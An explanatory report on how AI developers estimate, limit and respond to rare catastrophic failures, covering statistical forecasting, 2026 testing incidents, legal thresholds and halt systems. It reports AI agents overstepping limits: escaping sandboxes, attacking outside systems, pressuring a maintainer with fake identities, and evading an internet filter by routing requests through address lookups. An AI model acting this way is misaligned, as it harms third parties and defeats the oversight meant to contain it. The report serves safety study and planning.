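A grid operator knows the output of its largest generator, and a clearing house can calculate what each member would lose if prices doubled. An AI developer has no comparable list of possible failures and their sizes, so it has to estimate how often its system might do something seriously harmful and, separately, how much damage would follow. Tests can help estimate the frequency, within limits that are easy to calculate.

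### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a company gives an AI agent n test tasks and the agent passes them all. If the agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the agent could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times in a million. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Supporting a rate of one in a billion, the figure that aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures per flight hour, would take about 3 billion clean tests.

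Very rare faults will probably stay hidden until customers find them. A fault that occurs on average once in 10 million uses has a 0.03% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests. The chance that it occurs at least once in 10 million uses is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 63%. In 30 million uses, the chance is 95%.

The rule also requires independent tests. If the company's 3,000 tests are 30 versions of each of 100 tasks, and the agent handles every version of a task in the same way, the company has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper limit is then 3%, thirty times as high.

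### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so a query that got a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that have both passed so far might have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

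To forecast the riskiest query among many more than they tested, Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a much shorter record of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, even if nobody knows the distribution of the rest. Pareto tails produce one pattern, and quantities with a fixed maximum usually produce another. Jones and colleagues assume the third, the *Gumbel*, in which extremes become rarer roughly exponentially.

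They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and they convert it back into a probability.

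An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1-in-100-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. Under this method, it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
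|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

A company that asked each of 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly miss a very rare harmful answer. It can still measure the probability of such an answer, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers have used those probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

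They had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk in much larger samples and compared the forecasts with the results. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a forecast was typically too high or too low:

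| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level, from 1,000 tests | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in all, from 1,000 tests | 20 times | 300 times |

A minority of very bad forecasts raised the average error to a factor of 50. For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The extreme value method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a company to release a system too early.

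Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to get a harmful answer, because small chances add up over many queries. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A developer that handles billions of queries a day would have to extrapolate much further.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

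Calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer leaves out the other ways a model could word it. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would catch them, but would take a great deal of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation through *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a source that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference between that source and the original model.

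The source is a deliberately unsafe version of the model. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to the model's activity while it writes. They then sample answers from this version and calculate:

Estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if an AI judge rates the answer harmful and 0 if not. The original model produces that answer with probability p(x), and the unsafe model produces it with probability q(x).

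Suppose the unsafe version writes 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/2,000, so the 100 answers add up to 0.05. Dividing that by the 500 attempts gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would have had only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

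The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. But it requires access to the model's internal workings and relies on an AI judge, which can misclassify answers. Angell and colleagues tested it on small open models that answered single questions, so its accuracy for agents working on long tasks is unknown.

Their results show that testing each request only once can be misleading. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. An ordinary rewording of one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised the chance of a harmful answer from roughly 1 in 8 million to 28%.

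Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among requests they had set aside, and the forecasts were reliable. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the requests they set aside were close variants of ones they had tested. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails. Neither method can forecast the effect of such changes, only the effect of more queries of the same kind.

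Neither method measures harm. A dangerous answer counts once whether the user ignores it or uses it to kill people, so a planner still has to estimate how much harm the failure would cause.

### The 2026 intrusions during testing

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI had asked them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the developers' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused.

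Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. That is 21% of the model's runs, so the behaviour was not rare in this setting. If each run had the same independent chance of showing the behaviour, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing it. More of the usual tests might never have revealed it, because those tests did not recreate the conditions that produced it.

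The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One agent's action made similar actions by others easier, and a calculation based on independent tests would not include that effect.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other cases, in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Pre-release checks had not led the company to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

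Anthropic's understanding of the intrusions changed as it investigated. Its first search, through about 141,000 records of model activity, missed one of the four intrusions. A second search covered 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, though it did not consider this a new kind of failure.

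These cases can't show how often an AI agent will attack someone in ordinary use. The models were doing hacking exercises without their normal safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely elsewhere. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions in its test. But it said that they were more severe than it had anticipated, and that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped them. An organisation that judged severity by the final damage would record AISI's incident as almost harmless.

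When a test asks a model what it would do, the answer can differ from what the model actually does. In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the software project in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When also explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would hurt real people.

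This matters for the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who also tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. They used multiple-choice questions and warned that the answers might not match the model's behaviour on more open-ended tasks. A forecast could therefore predict the answers correctly and still be wrong about what an agent will do.

Simulation results can be misleading because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also suspected that a newer Claude model attacked less partly because it more often considered that it might be in a safety test.

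### Putting a figure on harm that has not happened

The United States already asks insurers to estimate losses from disasters that have never occurred. In one exercise for its terrorism insurance programme, the government described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the hour and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

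*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular process for estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge and price risks, estimates its probability and cost. An agency combines these estimates with estimates for past events, publishes the result and commissions the next scenario.

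Possible catastrophes fall into three groups: those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past losses covers just the first group. Each new scenario moves an event out of the unimagined group, so underwriters can assign it a frequency and a cost. In a simple model, a type of event that happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average adds λ × ξ to the expected annual loss. Leaving out an imagined event is equivalent to setting its λ to zero.

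A company could apply the same method to one of its own systems. Suppose its AI agents keep the accounts of 3,000 clients. One night a faulty update makes them overwrite old entries, and nobody notices for nine hours. By then, 1,200 clients' backups have copied the corrupted data. Restoring the other 1,800 clients costs $50,000 each, rebuilding the 1,200 from paper and bank records costs $400,000 each, and legal work costs $30 million:

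| Time before staff notice | Clients without a clean backup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1,200 | $600 million |
| 1 hour | 300 | $285 million |

The scenario also shows that noticing the fault eight hours earlier would save $315 million, and that the company should find out how quickly backups copy bad data. Underwriters might roughly agree on the cost of such an update even if they disagree about whether one happens once in 200 years or once in 5,000.

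Carpenter and colleagues argue that scenario writers and underwriters should work independently, that scenarios should include plenty of causal detail, and that planners should study several kinds of risk in parallel. This detail shows which human or machine decisions could have prevented the loss. But each extra detail makes the exact story less likely, and perhaps more convincing. An underwriter who did not write the story has less reason to become attached to it.

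This is still a proposal, and the underwriters would have little data on AI losses. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to go beyond describing scenarios and estimate the largest probable loss, the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and how one failure could spread from company to company.

### Fewer failures per use, larger worst cases

Public data suggest that a single use of an AI system has become less likely to cause an incident. Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and usage for 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while usage grew to about four and a half times its previous level, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over two years. They caution that the data are noisy and cover a short period.

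At the same time, they argue, the largest losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI-written search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies.

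These are selected examples, not a fitted trend, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The growing number of incidents would probably have raised the largest loss even if each incident were no more dangerous than before. If AI losses have a tail index of about 1, as many cyber losses do, four times as many incidents will make the typical largest loss about four times as big.

A more direct reason to expect larger losses is that AI agents can work alone for longer. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete without human help is doubling about every four months, and that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. An agent that works alone for a day can do more damage before anyone checks than one that answers a single question. A company that estimates its worst case from last year's incidents may therefore be basing it on a less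 capable system than the one it now uses.

### When thousands of customers share a model

A customer's own records can't show how far a failure would spread. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and a bad update from its provider costs each of them $100,000 before they can stop using the model. Each company's loss is modest, but that one update costs them $1 billion in total.

Trout and colleagues cite a figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of business deployments. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents depend on. A single change to a model can quickly reach all its users. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions.

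One failure would not usually affect all 80% of deployments. If the three providers had equal shares, a fault at one would reach about 27% of deployments. It might reach fewer, because each provider offers several models that tend to fail in different ways. Most application developers also keep a second provider's model ready. This backup works well if the first model stops responding, but is less useful if the first model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

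Other failures could cross from one provider to another. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that work on many companies' models, and harmful instructions that pass from one agent to the next. Agents from different businesses could set off a chain reaction, as trading programs have done in stock markets. So far, none of these AI failures has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among interacting agents.

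The total also depends on whose losses are included. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. A developer that counted only claims against itself might estimate a small fraction of either figure.

### What laws and companies call a catastrophe

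Lawmakers have set thresholds that a planner can compare with these estimates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

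New York's legislature originally set the thresholds in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 changed these to match California's figures, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, but it names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

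Companies have used much higher figures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe.

| Rule or framework | People harmed | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
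| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A failure that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. Companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tighten their safeguards when a model's abilities reach a set level. They rarely try to predict the number of deaths. Abilities are easier to test than damage, but a company learns little from these tests about how much harm an ordinary bad update would do.

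The California law also covers only harm that arises when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. An accounting error that cost clients $2 billion might not qualify. Because the thresholds are fixed, they don't account for whether the victims can absorb the loss. An organisation can use the legal definitions to find out what it must assess, but it needs its own estimate of what it and its customers could not survive.

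### Do such estimates claim too much?

Multiplying a probability by a cost gives a figure that looks like a measurement, even when both numbers are guesses. Carpenter and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Analysts can normally list what might go wrong with a new medicine, and doctors know what liver damage looks like. With advanced AI, nobody can list all the harmful events, so nobody can assign them probabilities that add up properly, and the worst event may be one that no scenario includes.

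Precise methods have failed on easier problems. The 2015 estimate of the largest possible data breach was too low by a factor of 15, even though the researchers had hundreds of past breaches to study. An AI company has far less evidence, and its managers may treat an underwriter's guess as fact once it appears in a budget.

Carpenter and colleagues reply that refusing to estimate unfamiliar disasters is usually worse, because a company still has to choose a budget and will by default base it on what has already happened. They accept that their process can't remove the uncertainty, but they expect it to reduce complacency. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, since people who have to explain how a disaster would unfold may find some of the steps implausible.

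Trout and colleagues add that nuclear insurers were rating accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data. They credit this partly to the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections. This is encouraging for AI, but the comparison is imperfect because a nuclear plant changes little from year to year, while an AI product may change every few months.

An estimate deserves more confidence if someone can check it. Jones and colleagues could compare their forecasts with the results and report how often they were wrong. Nobody can do that for a once-in-1,000-years disaster, but a company can check parts of the scenario, such as how long staff take to notice a bad update or how many backups the update would corrupt. It can also publish a range instead of a single number. A range of $200 million to $2 billion is imprecise, but it is enough to show that a $5 million reserve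 would not cover the worst case.

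## How can an AI developer limit the worst failure and be ready to respond to it?

A developer that knows roughly what its worst failure would cost can make that failure less likely, make it smaller, or prepare to repair the damage. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-protection*, which lowers the probability of a loss, from *self-insurance*, which lowers its size. Against burglary, a better lock is self-protection, and keeping less cash in the house is self-insurance. Buying an insurance policy leaves the loss as large as before but makes someone else pay for it.

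Safeguards can make a failure less likely or limit the damage it does. Testing an update makes a bad one less likely to reach clients, while releasing it to a few clients first limits the damage if it is bad. Much of a response budget also reduces the loss, because it pays for halting an agent sooner and restoring lost data. Compensation moves the loss from the victims to the developer without reducing the total.

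Suppose a firm with $400 million of capital faces a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $600 million failure. Its expected loss is $6 million a year, and halving either the probability or the size would cut that to $3 million. But halving only the probability would still leave the firm bankrupt if the failure happened, whereas halving the size would leave it with $100 million.

### Ways to shrink the largest loss

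An invented company uses AI agents to pay suppliers on behalf of 500 clients, each of which keeps $2 million in an account. At first every agent can reach every account, so a single agent could lose $1 billion. The company has several ways to reduce that:

| Measure | Harm it limits | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can reach only one client's account | Loss from one faulty agent, to $2 million | Agents can't compare clients' bills to spot a dishonest supplier |
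| All agents together can pay out at most $100,000 a minute | Loss before someone stops them, to $6 million an hour | A month-end run of $200 million takes 33 hours |
| Staff keep a backup of the payment records that the agents' passwords don't open | Lost records, to those made since the last copy | Almost none for clients, but staff must practise restoring it |
| Payments to new suppliers wait 24 hours | Money sent to fraudsters, if someone checks in time | New suppliers wait a day |
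| Updates go to 25 clients first | Loss from a faulty update, to $50 million | Other clients wait for improvements, including security fixes |
| Agents can connect to the bank but not the open internet | Attacks on outsiders and leaks through the web | Agents can't check a supplier's website |

The first limit holds only if agents go wrong one at a time. A faulty update could make all 500 agents empty their accounts, and the possible loss would again be $1 billion. The cap on payments per minute would still work, provided the bank enforces it and the agents can't raise it. A cap on the size of each payment would reduce the possible loss much less, because an agent could make thousands of small ones.

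How well staged release works depends on how quickly faults appear. If the company adds 25 clients a week and a fault takes 25 days to appear, the update will have reached 100 clients with $200 million between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first and slowed some releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than making it unable to do it. In an internal evaluation described by OpenAI, staff told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed-off environment it ran in, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up, so a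 barrier may fail against a newer model even if it stopped earlier ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When the market opened on 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital kept sending orders because a known defect stopped it from registering those it had already filled. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the regulator's announcement, reproduced in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

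Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order quoted by Courthouse News. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy.

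Since 2011, the SEC had already required brokers to have controls for erroneous and duplicate orders, and for orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits (summarised in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not connected it to the system that sent orders, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its limits. They kept going out while staff looked for the fault. Investment Executive reports that Knight had also failed to act on automated emails about the problem that arrived before the market opened.

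A working limit on trades could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Its purchases and sales came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, and it lost about 7% of that total. If the unwanted trades built up evenly, a $200 million limit would have stopped the software after about 80 seconds, and a 7% loss would have been $14 million. The firm would have had to choose the measure carefully, because a limit based on purchases minus sales would have counted only $350 million by the end of the 45 minutes. Any limit low enough to help would also sometimes block genuine orders on a busy day.

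Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The SEC (2013) also faulted the firm for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked.

### The response, step by step

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a response framework with four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. In the first stage, a developer decides which events should trigger a response and writes down who will do what. After a failure, staff have to detect it, halt the agent, contain the damage, preserve evidence, notify others, restore what they can and compensate the victims.

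Developers need people as well as software to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Too many false alarms are also a problem, because staff have to check each one.

Halting an agent stops it from doing anything new, but staff still have to contain the effects of what it has already done, for instance by cancelling passwords it copied and shutting down programs it started. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, stopping the first agent would not have been enough, because other agents reused its accounts.

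To find the cause of a failure, investigators need records of what users asked, what the agent did, how its permissions changed and who approved the changes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that keeping these records raises privacy concerns, and that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for an investigation. Containment can also destroy evidence. For example, wiping an infected computer stops the damage but erases the record of what happened, so staff should copy the disk first if the delay is safe.

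Some laws set deadlines for telling the authorities:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

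These deadlines don't cover everything that victims want to know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, but didn't tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane accepted the company should have been much faster. He also said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once. A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning immediately and a full account later.

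Staff should restore data only after containing the failure, or the same fault may damage it again. Compensation may also have to come quickly, because a client that can't pay its wages on Friday may not survive until a court decides who was at fault.

### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks.

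*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described OpenAI's new rules, which included stronger isolation, fewer standing permissions and wider monitoring. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI said that securing its research had caused great cost and delay.

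On 20 September another agent got around its internet restrictions. Its task was to find obscure information without using the internet. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that after a filter blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach a public chatbot, it sent messages through the service that looks up website addresses. It first asked a simple question about France, then made 18 more requests for help.

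The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported. That was five times the limit the August rules set for the most urgent alerts.

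OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, a large stored copy of web pages that agents can search without connecting to real sites.

Some insiders had doubted that isolation was practical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them. An OpenAI security engineer had pointed out that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many outside tools. OpenAI took the less drastic step of isolating the environments the models work in.

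Even partial connections turned out to be risky. OpenAI kept a few after July for tasks such as logging and checking identities. When it had AI agents attack them, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The ban on live internet access applies only during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for research, use by staff and public release. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on real-time monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

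OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company announced the same month. Every research job has an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone has ordered a stop, the model produces nothing more. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the research models stop as well. That is safer than letting them run unchecked, but one breakdown can interrupt all the company's research.

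Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program around the model may keep running after the model stops. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have halted useful work.

### What a slower halt costs

The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or a monitoring program, orders a stop. The total loss also depends on how long it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do:

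Loss = harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt)

Suppose an agent does $100,000 of harm a minute. The table combines the speed of OpenAI's September alert with three ways of stopping the agent. It also covers a failure that spreads, such as corrupted data that other systems copy, where the total harm starts at $1,000 and doubles every ten minutes:

| Response after an alert at 15 minutes | Total time | Loss at a steady rate | Loss if harm doubles every ten minutes |
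|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide in 3 minutes, and the halt takes 35 seconds | 19 minutes | $1.9 million | $3,600 |
| Staff decide in 30 minutes, and the halt takes 35 seconds | 46 minutes | $4.6 million | $24,000 |
| Staff stop the agent by hand after 2.5 hours | 165 minutes | $16.5 million | $93 million |

At the steady rate, cutting the time a halt takes from 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would save about $58,000. Taking 3 minutes instead of 30 to decide whether to halt would save $2.7 million. The decision is slow partly because stopping a large training run by mistake is expensive, so a developer can speed it up by agreeing beforehand that nobody will be blamed for a false alarm.

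A fast enough failure can still do a lot of damage in 35 seconds. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in that time.

A developer can also use the formula to cap the harm its agents can do per minute. If it has $5 million in reserve and needs 165 minutes to stop an agent, it should set the cap at about $30,000 a minute. If it can stop the agent in 19 minutes, it can raise the cap to about $260,000 a minute.

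OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying records of the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, and an unfamiliar one may be harder to detect.

### Plans at other developers and in governments

Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, according to InfoCom. In August 2026, Anthropic had argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim was too confident, given what Anthropic concluded in September about its models' recklessness in tests.

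OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety policies for their most capable models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha credits them with firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and with naming who decides. But the policies mostly cover what each company will do alone, and don't specify how several companies and governments would respond together if, for example, a model copied itself to outside computers.

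Governments have had longer to work on limiting and responding to disasters in other fields. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies self-protection and self-insurance to whole countries. Britain's influenza plans, which focused on coping with the sick, were mostly self-insurance.

Mengesha describes three arrangements that AI companies could copy. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead agency that regularly brings the sector's owners together. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report signs of a dangerous outbreak within a fixed time. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries don't have to agree on terms during an emergency.

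Mengesha proposes a similar register for AI. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Parts of such a system already exist. Anthropic has an agreement with Singapore that covers incident response. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, based on two months of work on flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then warn a few organisations that need time to prepare. Governments are warned next, then more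 companies, and finally the public. Warning people earlier gives them more time to protect themselves but makes a leak to attackers more likely.

### Harm that no response can repair

Knight could get rid of its unwanted shares, though at a heavy loss. But no response budget can bring back people who have died, or recall instructions for making a pathogen once others have copied them. If thieves copy a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can't be sure of recovering every copy.

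A quick response can still help after a death, because stopping the agent may prevent another. When the harm is complete before anyone reacts, the developer has to rely on safeguards.

A developer should also keep the emergency plan, the list of people to call and the halt system's controls where its AI agents cannot access them. This is a small precaution compared with the loss it could prevent.

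### Does preparing for failure weaken prevention?

Mengesha argues that AI companies and researchers have concentrated on prevention, and that spending the next dollar on preparing to respond would often do more good. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time will sometimes fail. Companies underinvest in preparation because they pay for it themselves while many others benefit. But Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for risks to humanity's survival.

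However, a developer confident in its response may take less care. Ehrlich and Becker found a similar problem with insurance. According to Healthcare Economist, their analysis implies that customers have a reason to take care if doing so lowers their premiums. If the insurer can't see how careful they are, they will probably take less care, because the policy makes a loss less painful.

A response budget can have a similar effect without an insurer. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a failure from 2% to 1%. If the failure would cost $600 million, the safeguard saves an average of $6 million a year. If backups and a fast halt would limit the cost to $30 million, the safeguard saves only $300,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer is financially better off without it.

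That decision is reasonable if the $30 million estimate is right and includes everyone's losses. If the backups are incomplete and the failure costs $300 million, the developer saves $1 million a year but accepts an extra $3 million a year in expected losses. BP's skimmers show how easily an organisation can overestimate its ability to respond.

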